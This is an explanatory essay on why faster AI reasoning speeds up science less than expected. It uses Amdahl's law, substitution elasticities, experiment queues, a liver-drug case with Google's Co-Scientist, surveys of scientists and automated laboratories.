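# What still limits research as AI reasoning improves: experiments, slow feedback, human oversight and the division of work between people and AI

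## The stages of research and what a bottleneck is

Scientific research means finding out things that nobody yet knows and giving other people good grounds to believe them. In most fields it runs as a loop. A researcher chooses a question, forms a hypothesis (a proposed answer that a test could prove wrong), designs and runs a test, analyses the results, and starts again with a better hypothesis or a different question. AI can now do a fair part of this loop quickly and cheaply, but not all of it, and a project can't finish until its slowest necessary part is done.

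The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage. This training also enables them to summarise papers, write code and work through problems in steps. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal, carrying out many steps by itself. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay on agents in science, contrasts agents with chatbots, which answer queries. An agent breaks its goal into steps, runs several of them at once, calls databases, writes code (which may drive a laboratory robot) and corrects some of its own errors. It still sometimes makes things up, and a single invented claim deep in a long output can spoil the whole output.

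A bottleneck is the stage or input that limits how fast a whole project can go, so speeding up the other stages helps little. When stages run strictly one after another, Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the maximum overall speedup. Most projects are less orderly. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), an analysis of AI in hardware design, points out that elapsed time depends on the critical path (the longest chain of steps that must each wait for the one before), on competition for the same equipment, and on when the people needed are free. A program that drafts a circuit in a minute instead of a day doesn't speed up the project if the draft would have waited until Thursday's review anyway. So the bottleneck need not be the stage that takes the most working hours, and counting the hours saved can mislead about how much sooner a result will arrive.

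"AI research" can mean research in any field done with AI, or research that improves AI itself. The two can overlap, as in The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that takes machine-learning experiments from first idea to draft paper entirely in software. But evidence about one is often weak evidence about the other. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, an essay from Los Alamos National Laboratory, cites OpenAI's own count that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. That figure concerns people who build AI and whose experiments run on computers. A biologist who has to grow cells is in a different position, and DeBardeleben notes that even for OpenAI, more work does not translate directly into more progress.

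### A search for a liver drug

Liver fibrosis is scarring that builds up when a virus, alcohol or fat injures the liver over a long period. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* that it causes about a million deaths a year and has few treatments. Their team, based mainly at Stanford and Google, used an AI system to help choose existing drugs that might stop the scarring.

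A project like this passes through roughly nine stages. The table below follows *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025), which counts only the experiment as physical and the other eight stages as mainly cognitive. That is a fair description of the work, but it leaves out the waiting and the points at which somebody has to take responsibility, so the last column adds both.

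| Stage | In the search for a liver drug | What mostly takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Studies of how scars form and what existing drugs do | Reasoning |
| Hypothesis | Which process in the cell a drug should block | Reasoning, and a choice among rival ideas |
| Design | Tissue, doses, comparisons, measurements | Reasoning |
| Permission | Ethics review; the regulator's consent before a human trial | Waiting, and decisions someone must answer for |
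| Experiment | Growing tissue, adding drugs, taking images; later, treating patients | Physical work and waiting |
| Analysis | Turning images and gene readings into numbers | Reasoning |
| Interpretation | What the numbers support, in tissue and in people | Reasoning, and a judgement someone must defend |
| Writing | A paper with methods and data | Reasoning |
| Review | Other scientists' criticism, revision, an editor's verdict | Waiting, reasoning and a decision |

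The AI system was Google's Co-Scientist, a group of cooperating agents built on the language model Gemini and described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026). A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. Some agents then search the literature and draft hypotheses, others criticise them, one ranks them in a tournament, and another revises them. The scientist can add ideas, impose constraints or steer at any point. Guan and colleagues asked for testable hypotheses about epigenomic changes in fibrosis, meaning changes that affect which genes a cell uses without altering the genes themselves. Co-Scientist proposed three protein families as drug targets. For comparison, Gary Peltz, one of the study's authors, read the literature himself and chose two other targets.

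The team ran the experiment in organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. Their collagen-producing cells glow, so a camera can follow the scarring over time. On day 10 of growth, the researchers put 10,000 immature liver cells into each small well. On day 13, they added a protein that provokes scarring, with or without a drug. They measured the glow at intervals from day 17 to as late as day 31.

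The drugs against Peltz's two targets did not reduce scarring. Of Co-Scientist's three targets, one failed, and its drug was toxic to the cells. Drugs against the other two blocked scarring at doses that did no visible harm, and one of these drugs, vorinostat, is already sold as a cancer treatment. Five targets are far too few to rank a person against an AI. Earlier work in cells and rodents had also hinted that vorinostat might have an effect, but the reasoning stages still produced something worth testing.

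The next stage was analysis of twenty to forty images of each organoid at each time point, then of gene readings from 613,826 single cells. Interpretation is harder to hand over to AI. The organoids contain no immune cells, which play an important part in real liver disease, so the result supports only the claim that vorinostat reduces scarring in this tissue. Finding out whether the drug would help patients requires giving it to them.

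That would start the loop again, and this time getting permission would be a serious stage. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drug trials. According to its *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, an application to test a drug in people must contain animal data and any earlier human experience, details of manufacture, a full trial plan, the investigators' qualifications, and commitments to obtain patients' informed consent and review by an ethics board. Doctors may also need to apply to study an approved drug, such as vorinostat, for a new disease. After applying, applicants must wait 30 calendar days before starting the trial. A language model could draft most of the paperwork, but a physician would still have to take responsibility for the patients.

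The trial takes far longer than the 30 days. When the FDA approved resmetirom, the first treatment for liver scarring due to fatty liver disease, it relied on biopsies taken 12 months into a 54-month trial of 888 people. It required the company to complete the trial to show whether patients fare better. Most patients with this disease take years or even decades to get measurably worse, so even 12 months was a short wait for a result. *Liver Fibrosis*, a 2026 review, dates the approval to 2024 and lists another candidate, VK2809, whose mid-stage trial started in 2019 and had still not finished.

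Writing and review add months, though it is hard to say how many of them are idle. *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Inchai and colleagues, 2025), a first version of the liver study, was posted in May 2025 and covered 14 drugs. The journal version appeared four months later and covered 25, so part of the interval was probably spent on more laboratory work. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), the paper on Co-Scientist itself, went online in February 2025, and *Nature* published it 15 months later.

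*Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why some of these stages are harder to automate than others: the inputs may be scattered or unreliable, the space of options may be too large to search, the task may need complicated hardware, or nobody may be able to state the goal precisely enough for a machine. Growing organoids is hard to automate for the third reason, and choosing which drug deserves a trial is hard for the fourth. The list reasonably leaves out waiting, which is a different sort of obstacle because it remains even when a stage is automated. A robot that adds a drug on day 13 still has to wait until day 31 for the day-31 image.

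### Checking, validation and two measures of speed

"Validation" has more than one meaning in this literature. The Google DeepMind essay uses it both for a computer confirming a proof and for a laboratory testing a drug, and these need separate names. Checking means finding out whether an AI output (a proof, a program, an analysis, a claim) is correct. Experimental validation means testing a hypothesis or a design against the physical world. In the liver project, checking includes confirming that the papers Co-Scientist cites exist and support what it takes from them, and that the image software counts cells properly. Adding the drug to the tissue is experimental validation. An idea can pass checking and still fail experimental validation. Co-Scientist's unsuccessful target was a sensible, testable suggestion, but rereading the argument would not have revealed that the drug would poison the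 cells.

A better-known case shows how easily the two are confused. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how certain pieces of DNA that spread antibiotic resistance cross from one species of bacteria to another. They found that the DNA takes tails from viruses to get into new hosts. Before they published, Penadés put the problem to Co-Scientist, which within two days returned five ranked explanations, with the team's own at the top. Google DeepMind says that starting with this idea would have saved the team years. That may well be right, since a good first guess can keep a laboratory from pursuing many wrong ones. But Penadés could recognise the answer because his group had already done the experiments. A laboratory starting from nothing would still have had to test even the best of the five explanations.

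Speed also has two measures. Latency is the time one test takes from start to result, and throughput is the number of tests finished per unit of time. Guan and colleagues had high throughput. They compared 25 drugs using images from 16,333 organoids, many of which grew at the same time. But each test still took 18 days, from adding the drug on day 13 to taking the last image on day 31, regardless of the number of wells.

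The difference matters most when each test depends on the last. Suppose a question needs five rounds of tests, each run to day 31 and designed using the results of the one before. Even with fresh tissue always ready, the five rounds require 90 days of waiting. An AI system that cuts the thinking between rounds from a week to an hour shortens the project by about four weeks, but the 90 days of waiting remain. More wells help only if researchers can replace some rounds by testing many options at once. Better reasoning could also reduce the number of rounds, for example from five to three, by helping researchers choose more informative tests.

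### Three kinds of field

Fields differ greatly in how much of a project consists of such waiting. In mathematics and much of software, the whole loop can run in a computer because the problem, the candidate answers and the decisive check are all text or code. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean and have a program confirm every step. DeBardeleben uses the degree–diameter problem as a measure of how fast such a field can move. The problem is to build the largest possible network in which no point has more than a set number of links and no two points are more than a set number of steps apart. A public table tracks the records for 126 combinations of these two limits. Its log lists 192 new records in 2026 by 7 October, covering 80 of the combinations. The log's older entries are incomplete, and although AI-assisted methods arrived at the same time as the surge,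 nobody has shown that AI caused it.

Even in these fields, computers do not do all of a researcher's work. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), a paper on using AI to improve the performance of computer systems, reports a survey of 31 doctoral students about how they spend their time. Designing algorithms took 21.5% of it and evaluating them 20.1%. The paper proposes to automate these two stages, but nearly 60% of the students' time went to other work. The sample is small and the figures are the students' own estimates, but they suggest that research can involve much more than searching for solutions and scoring them, even when it needs no physical experiments. Research that improves AI also belongs largely to this first kind, though its experiments depend on a limited supply of computing power.

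Fields that need a laboratory, such as chemistry and most of cell biology, are the second kind. In these fields, cells have to grow and reactions have to finish. Automated laboratories, in which robots run experiments and software chooses the next one, can work through the night and handle many samples. DeBardeleben expects them to be most useful where specimens, protocols and instruments can follow a standard pattern. Organoids in identical wells nearly fit this pattern.

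The third kind needs people, field observations or rare facilities, as in clinical trials, ecology, astronomy and physics at large accelerators. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of how AI might assist physical scientific work, draws on interviews with 12 scientists at their workplaces, in fields that included nuclear science, remote field robotics and ecological fieldwork. Most of this work would be hard to fit into a standard format such as a well plate. A telescope has a fixed number of observing nights, and a missed observation may be impossible to repeat.

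Many projects cross from one kind to another, as the liver drug does on its way from Co-Scientist to organoids to patients. DeBardeleben gives an invented but realistic example from materials science. Agents propose 10,000 compositions for a material that must survive an extreme environment, and simulations cut these to 40. The programme can afford to make six, and the instrument schedule has room for only two of them. Doubling the number of proposals would cost little and might slightly improve the final two, but the schedule would still have no room for a third.

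DeBardeleben supposes that AI has become better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that can be done on a computer. He raises the obvious objection that such AI would also make it cheaper to choose experiments and judge evidence, since both involve reasoning. He answers that a limit remains wherever a task depends on something reasoning cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or the authority to accept a risk. That seems right in principle, but it leaves open how large the limit is, because good simulations and well-chosen tests can also reduce the number of measurements a project needs. If reading, hypothesis, design, analysis and writing took almost no time or money, what would set the pace of research, and how much faster could research as a whole become?

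## How one slow stage limits the whole project

Suppose a project takes people 100 weeks, with 40 spent on reasoning (reading, designing, analysing, writing) and 60 on laboratory work. If an AI system does the reasoning 100 times as fast, the 40 weeks shrink to 0.4, but the laboratory work still takes 60, so the project takes 60.4 weeks. The whole project is then 1.66 times as fast, which is a useful gain but far smaller than the 100-fold speedup in reasoning.

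### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about programs that run on several processors at once. The formula that bears his name is short to derive. Let the original duration be 1, let p be the share of it that AI speeds up, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds up that share. The rest of the project still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated part takes p/s. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the overall speedup, S:

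S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example, p is 0.4 and s is 100. As s grows, p/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which here is 1.67. Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold speedup of reasoning, which brings the project down to 64 weeks. A hundredfold speedup saves another 3.6 weeks, and infinitely fast reasoning would save only three more days.

So the share p soon matters more than the speed s, and it is hard to estimate. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, imagines a biomedical project in which literature review and hypothesis generation take 5% of the timeline. Speeding up both a hundredfold saves less than 5% of the total. Much of the remaining time goes to steps that faster reading doesn't shorten: 12 to 18 months between submitting a grant proposal and receiving the award, years to recruit participants, many months to breed mice with the right genes,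 and more months for universities to agree on terms for sharing data and materials. But the 5% is only an illustration, and it leaves out analysis and writing, which AI also speeds up.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI system, offers a broader estimate. According to a detailed Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the study estimates that scientists spend 27.6% of their research time on data analysis, 16.0% on writing and communication, and 28.6% on gathering data. If analysis and writing took no time, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.77. This figure is uncertain because the shares come from a dataset that researchers built with a language model, and they exclude teaching, peer review and other duties, which by the same estimates fill 63.4% of a scientist's time. The shares also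 measure working hours rather than elapsed time, so p is probably smaller for a project with long waits in the laboratory.

### When better reasoning saves experiments

The figure of 1.66 depends on the laboratory work still taking 60 weeks. A research project may need fewer rounds of tests if people choose the tests better, whereas a computer program has a fixed list of operations.

Suppose the 60 weeks consist of six rounds of ten weeks each, and better reasoning finds the answer in three. Laboratory work then takes 30 weeks, reasoning takes 0.4, and the whole project takes 30.4 weeks. That is 3.3 times as fast as the original. The formula needs one more letter, r, for the factor by which the laboratory part shrinks:

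S = 1 / ((1 − p)/r + p/s)

With r at 2, the ceiling doubles from 1.67 to 3.33. Raising r is the main way around the limit set by Amdahl's law, and much of the disagreement about AI and science is about r. People who expect rapid progress tend to think that a very good reasoner would need far fewer experiments. They are partly right. A simulation can reduce the number of candidates that need laboratory testing. It can also settle a large branch of later work, which DeBardeleben gives as a reason to run it early even if its own result has little value. But r can't be the same for every stage, because a safety trial that has to follow patients for 54 months takes that long however well someone chose the drug.

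The laboratory work can also grow, or the project can require new work. If the AI system's output needs four extra weeks of checking, the original project takes 64.4 weeks instead of 60.4. The hundredfold speedup then saves slightly less time than a tenfold speedup with no extra checking.

### Reasoning and experiments as inputs

Amdahl's law gives the duration of one project. Economists usually ask a different question, namely how much research a laboratory or a country gets from the resources it has. They write output as a function of inputs, and a common choice is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

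Y = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, K is the amount of AI reasoning and L is laboratory capacity, which includes instruments, benches and technicians. (In most economics K stands for capital and L for labour.) The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much each input counts, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). If AI reasoning becomes 1% cheaper relative to laboratory work, σ is the percentage by which a laboratory that wants the most research for its money will raise its ratio of reasoning to laboratory work. This elasticity is high if reasoning can do much of what experiments do, and close to zero if every idea needs its own experiment.

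Equal weights and a σ of 0.5 (which means ρ = −1) turn the function into something much simpler:

Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

If laboratory capacity stays at L = 1 while reasoning grows, output rises from 1 at K = 1 to 1.33 at K = 2 and 1.98 at K = 100. It never reaches 2, however large K becomes. This is Amdahl's law again, with p = 0.5 and K in place of s. Other values of σ give very different results, as the table shows for equal weights and L = 1.

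| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output when K = 10 | Output when K = 100 | Ceiling as K grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.55 | 4.46 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | None |

Whenever σ is below 1, the inputs are complements and there is a ceiling, which may be low or extremely high. At a σ of 0.9, the ceiling is 512, too high to worry almost anyone. Almost everybody accepts that AI and experiments are complements, but the size of the effect depends on how strongly they are complements, which is much harder to measure.

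A second elasticity often appears alongside σ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the elasticity of an output as the percentage by which it changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. In the example with a ceiling of 2, this elasticity starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.01 when K reaches 100, so 1% more reasoning then raises output by only about 0.01%. The paper uses the idea in a model of AI systems that improve AI, but in laboratories too, a large effect from the first increases in AI reasoning doesn't show that later increases will have the same effect.

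### Weak links

A real project has many more than two inputs. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the many-task version for whole economies in 2017, and Charles Jones returned to it in 2026. They argue that growth may depend less on the tasks people have learned to do very well than on the weak links, which are the tasks that are essential and hard to improve.

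In a chain of ten equally important tasks, combined as in the formula with σ at 0.5, total output rises by a factor of 1.98 if AI makes five of the tasks 100 times as productive. If AI does the same for nine tasks, output rises by a factor of 9.2. With all ten, it rises by a factor of 100, so improving the tenth task adds far more than improving the first nine together.

This makes the effect of AI hard to predict. Impressive progress on half the tasks may barely change the total, so weak results today don't prove that AI is bad at those tasks. Nor does a long run of modest gains show that gains will stay modest, because automating the last few tasks could have a very large effect. Anthropic's economic model shows a similar pattern. For statistics and computer science, PyTorchKR reports scenarios in which current AI capabilities roughly double research output, while full automation of every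 non-physical stage raises it as much as 15 or 16 times. The study presents these as scenarios that follow from assumptions, not as forecasts, and employees of a company that sells the AI system in question helped write it. Both fields also involve very little physical work that could slow research down.

The usual reply to the weak-links argument is that when one task holds up a project, people look for a way round it. A laboratory with too little time for mouse experiments may use cells instead, mine the data from old experiments, or buy more cages. Each of these amounts to a higher σ, and σ is usually higher over ten years than over one because people have had time to reorganise.

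Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from Blekhman, who argues mostly for the other side. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains came in the late 1990s, but only after organisations had restructured work around what computers did well. Blekhman expects science to follow the same path, or perhaps a worse one. His present-day example is Capable, a San Francisco startup that announced a laboratory able to go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the six modules in the company's platform. To reach 24 hours, Capable also built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance, and kept veterinarians on standby.

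Blekhman concludes that the speed came from the laboratory and not from the AI. That is right as far as it goes. But it is also roughly what the reply predicts. Once design had become cheap, it was worth a company's money to rebuild the slow stages around it. (The 24 hours are the company's own claim, and first data on a compound is a long way from a drug.)

Substitutes are often faster but worse in some other way. A reader's comment on Blekhman's essay gives a small example from work with Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit FutureHouse that proposed a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested testing drugs on retinal cells taken directly from tissue, using fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells. According to the comment, the laboratory used a standard cell line and beads instead, because they were available and quicker. This would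 have produced a result sooner, but with materials less like those in a human eye.

The weak-links argument seems strongest where the slow stage supplies information that nothing else can, such as whether a drug harms people after three years of use. It is much less convincing where a stage is slow because of how an institution works, such as when a funder takes a year to read a proposal. Blekhman suggests that a funding decision within four weeks would do more for a project than analysing its data ten times faster, and a funder could make that change without AI.

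### When ideas arrive faster than tests finish

A laboratory can run only a limited number of tests at a time, and its projects share that capacity. When AI reasoning makes ideas easier to produce, more of them have to wait to be tested.

If a laboratory can finish five tests a month and its scientists think of four ideas a month worth testing, it can test them all. If an AI system then raised the supply to 12 ideas a month, finished tests would rise from four a month to five, a gain of 25% from three times as many ideas. The other seven ideas would be left waiting each month. After a year there would be 84 of them, and if the laboratory took them in order, a new idea would wait almost 17 months.

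Waits lengthen even before ideas arrive faster than the laboratory can test them. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, ideas arrive at random moments, the laboratory tests them one at a time, and some tests take longer than others. The average time from idea to result is then one month divided by the gap between monthly capacity and monthly arrivals. If the laboratory can test five ideas a month, the average is one month with four arrivals, two months with 4.5 and ten months with 4.9. If extra suggestions use up a laboratory's spare capacity, every project could therefore take longer, including the ones it would have done anyway.

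AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?* compares trying to produce more science to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the slowdown. The essay notes that the number of papers published per year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, in its assessment, stayed constant or slowed. The comparison is suggestive at best, because progress is much harder to measure than the number of papers, which is fairly reliable. Still, it makes it hard to treat a rise in papers as evidence of a rise in discoveries.

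A slow stage can limit research even in a field with no physical experiments. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which an unreleased AI model had produced after the company gave it about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI says an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service. Many of the proofs also exist in a form that a computer can verify, but the others may contain errors. DeBardeleben expects mathematicians' work of formalising, reviewing and correcting such results, and absorbing them into the rest of mathematics, to become the limiting stage.

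Unlike cars, hypotheses do not all have to be let through. A laboratory that tests the best five of 12 ideas each month may well learn more than one that tests all four of its ideas, even though the first leaves seven untested. Progress can therefore speed up while the backlog grows, if someone can tell which ideas are better. If nobody can, the extra ideas add little except reading time.

### What scientists report

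If these arguments are right, and AI has sped up reasoning but not experiments, scientists should find that the stage holding them back has moved later in the project and that untested ideas are piling up. Both effects should be stronger in fields that depend on physical work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on this so far. The team comes from Google, Google DeepMind, the research group MIT FutureTech and several universities.

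The team combined three sources of data. The first was a sample of about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini through its app, Google's search product and the interface that programmers use. To find the scientific interactions, the team removed those unrelated to work or from education, kept only those from occupations where research is concentrated, and then used a classifier to separate scientists from other people in those occupations. The second source was an inventory of specialised AI models for tasks such as predicting protein structures or forecasting the weather. It contained 2,690 models, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble's (2026) interview with Mihai Codreanu. The third was a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The team sorted all three by a common list of scientific tasks to compare what people use each kind of AI for.

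Nearly half of the scientists surveyed said they use AI every day. They use language models mainly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, classification and generating data. Codreanu and colleagues find limited overlap between the two kinds of model and conclude that they are complements. For instance, a scientist who gets more help with code may want a protein model more.

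On average, the scientists reported saving just under seven hours a week, and most put the time back into research. Seven hours is 17.5% of a 40-hour week, so by Amdahl's law, research would go about 1.2 times as fast if progress depended only on the remaining work. That is a respectable gain, but smaller than one might expect from tools that can draft an analysis in minutes. It would be smaller still where scientists also have to wait for an instrument.

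The findings on bottlenecks match the predictions quite well. About 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the previous two years, towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. However, more than half of the scientists did not report a downstream shift.

Scientists spend part of the time AI saves them checking its output. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (*Scientific American*), Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 89% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time on this checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. (Gamble gives the first figure as 88%.) Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has a net saving of five and a quarter hours.

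Gamble reports that scientists in health and the life sciences spend the highest share of the time they save with AI on checking, which in these fields means testing in a wet laboratory. Much of this testing would have been necessary even if a colleague had proposed the hypothesis, so some of the time that seems to be spent on checking AI's work may be time that biology research normally takes.

The survey's figure of seven hours saved rests on the scientists' own estimates, and people are not especially good at judging how long a task would have taken without help. Respondents were recruited through online panels, so Hall warns that frequent users of AI may be overrepresented. Most of the authors work for a company that develops and sells AI, which is a reason for extra caution about the time savings. It is less of a reason to doubt the backlog, since a company gains little by reporting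 that its product has left customers with unfinished work.

The larger difficulty is that the survey cannot show whether AI caused the backlog. AI was not the only thing that changed during the two years it asked about. Blekhman mentions cuts to the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and a laboratory that loses a technician will also accumulate untested ideas. Researchers would see the same growing backlog in either case. The survey also does not measure how good the untested hypotheses are. Codreanu told Gamble that many of them seem worth considering, but he offered this as an impression. The backlog is mainly a nuisance if most of them are poor, but if many are excellent, it is a large loss and a strong argument for building more laboratories.

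Records of how scientists use AI avoid some of these problems and support the same conclusion. In Anthropic's study, gathering data takes 28.6% of research time but accounts for only 11.5% of research sessions in the ordinary Claude product, while writing takes 16.0% of the time and accounts for 32.0% of the sessions. The researchers also ranked tasks by how well AI should in theory be able to do them. Scientists hardly used Claude for the bottom fifth, which contains most physical tasks. The classifier that sorted sessions by task was right in only 69% of test transcripts, though PyTorchKR notes that the broad pattern held when the researchers kept only its most confident classifications. Session counts also don't measure time saved. OpenAI researchers found a similar concentration among 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's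 scientific messages (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026, *Science at the Frontier*).

In the same study, 98% of survey respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. Their most common reason was that research tasks would get done faster. They may be right about the rate, but faster tasks are a weak reason to expect it unless those tasks are the ones holding up the project.

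How much physical experiments and data collection limit research depends heavily on the field. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, nearly a quarter of all respondents named one of these as their main constraint, and in the physical sciences and engineering it was closer to a third. Codreanu expects faster discovery in fields that can test hypotheses by computation, but says that even there researchers can run short of computing power, reliable data or money for large simulations.

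## Physical experiments and automated laboratories

Chemists, materials scientists and most biologists can't settle a hypothesis by computation alone. How much faster they could work depends on where the time in an experiment goes. They spend it obtaining materials, preparing samples, waiting for a reaction to finish or for something to grow, measuring the result, and dealing with failures, which usually mean repeating part or all of the work.

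Obtaining materials can take the longest. A program can suggest a thousand new molecules in an afternoon, but someone has to make each one before a laboratory can test it. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, points out that many molecules take months or years to make. Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT who has built software and hardware for this kind of work, calls the difficulty of turning designs into real substances the "execution gap".

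Robots help most with preparation, which is mainly weighing, mixing, labelling and moving things. They help with only part of measurement. A robot can load an X-ray machine all night, but it can't make each scan shorter.

Chemical reactions and biological growth take time, and an experiment can fail if it stops them too early. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, mixes powders, heats them in one of four furnaces and identifies the product with X-rays. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 17-day run in which the A-Lab tried to make 57 materials, keeping each sample at full heat for only four hours. It failed to make 17 of them, in 11 cases because the reactions were too slow. When the staff reground the failed samples by hand and heated them to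 higher temperatures, two more of the materials formed. Changing the conditions can therefore sometimes shorten the wait, but someone has to find out which changes work.

Failure is an ordinary part of the schedule. Only 30% of the 353 recipes that the A-Lab tried produced the intended material.

| Part of the experiment | Effect of robots | Effect of running more samples at once | What remains |
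|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining materials | Small | One delivery can supply many tests | Delivery times, and substances that nobody sells |
| Preparation | Large, including work at night | Large | Setting up and refilling the machines |
| Reaction or growth | None | More results per week, but the same wait for each | The time that chemistry or biology needs |
| Measurement | Moderate | Large if the instrument reads many samples together | The length of a scan |
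| Failure and repetition | Fewer slips, but new faults such as jams | Copies of a test can run side by side | A new round whenever the design was wrong |

### Skill that nobody has written down

Robots can do only what somebody has specified, and much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have not written down. An experienced technician can tell by eye whether cells look healthy and keeps samples sterile out of habit. People usually learn these skills by working next to someone who has them. Coley compares AI-written recipes to a classroom exercise in which children write instructions for a robot to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The instructions tend to omit details the children never had to think about.

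A language model that answers questions at any hour might make up for some of this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this idea with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had very little laboratory experience. The researchers ran it because they were concerned that AI could help untrained people acquire dangerous biological skills, but the results also bear on ordinary research. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. One group had the internet without AI, and the other had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone took safety training and a four-hour course on language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work.

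Of the 77 people with AI, four (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI appeared to help most with growing human cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. The difference in time was statistically significant, but the difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold.

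A lack of hands-on skill that text can't convey may explain only part of the difficulty. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach some laboratory skills better than a written exchange. But more than half of the group without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on unwritten skill. The AI group struggled more with a task that required analysing DNA sequences, for which the models often gave wrong answers. Those errors were failures of knowledge or reasoning, so later models may well do better.

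The trial can't rule out a useful effect on the core tasks either. Its designers expected 18.8% of people to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

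The result therefore applies to beginners without a teacher who received written advice from models that are now more than a year old. GPT-5 became available to the participants only two weeks before the trial ended. The same models might have helped a trained biologist more, since an expert can recognise a bad suggestion and ask a better question.

### How an automated laboratory works

Laboratories can also address the shortage of skilled workers by completely specifying a small part of the work and giving it to machines. People first decide what to improve, such as the yield of a reaction, and which ingredients and settings the machines may vary. Software then chooses a test, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the software updates its predictions before choosing the next test.

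Many automated laboratories choose tests by Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few attempts. The software predicts the result at every possible setting and estimates how far off each prediction might be. This estimated error is small near settings the laboratory has already tested and grows further away from them.

Suppose a chemist wants to know which temperature gives the most product and has run a few tests. The software predicts a yield of 61% at 210°C, give or take 2 points, and 56% at 240°C, give or take 12. One common rule adds the margin to the prediction, giving 63 at 210°C and 68 at 240°C, so the robot tests 240°C next because the yield there could be higher, even though the prediction is lower. If the yield turns out to be only 45%, the software lowers its predictions for similar temperatures and the robot tests other temperatures. A chemist could do these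 calculations on paper for one setting, but hardly anyone could for ten settings that affect one another.

Coley describes the best of these laboratories as "fenced-in explorers". They search quickly within a space that people have defined, and they are limited to hypotheses that their equipment can test.

### What the robots gain

In 2020 a team at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robotic chemist that ran 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026), the drug company Recursion has a system for photographing cells that can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week. Drug companies report time savings that are much smaller than these gains in throughput. Roche, for instance, says that AI helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25% faster.

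To show whether the machines chose their tests well, which neither of the experiment counts does, a laboratory has to run the same search twice, once with its software and once with another method. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected such comparisons. It uses an acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments the other method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the software needs. Across 33 published figures, the factor ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. It tended to be higher when the laboratory had more settings to vary.

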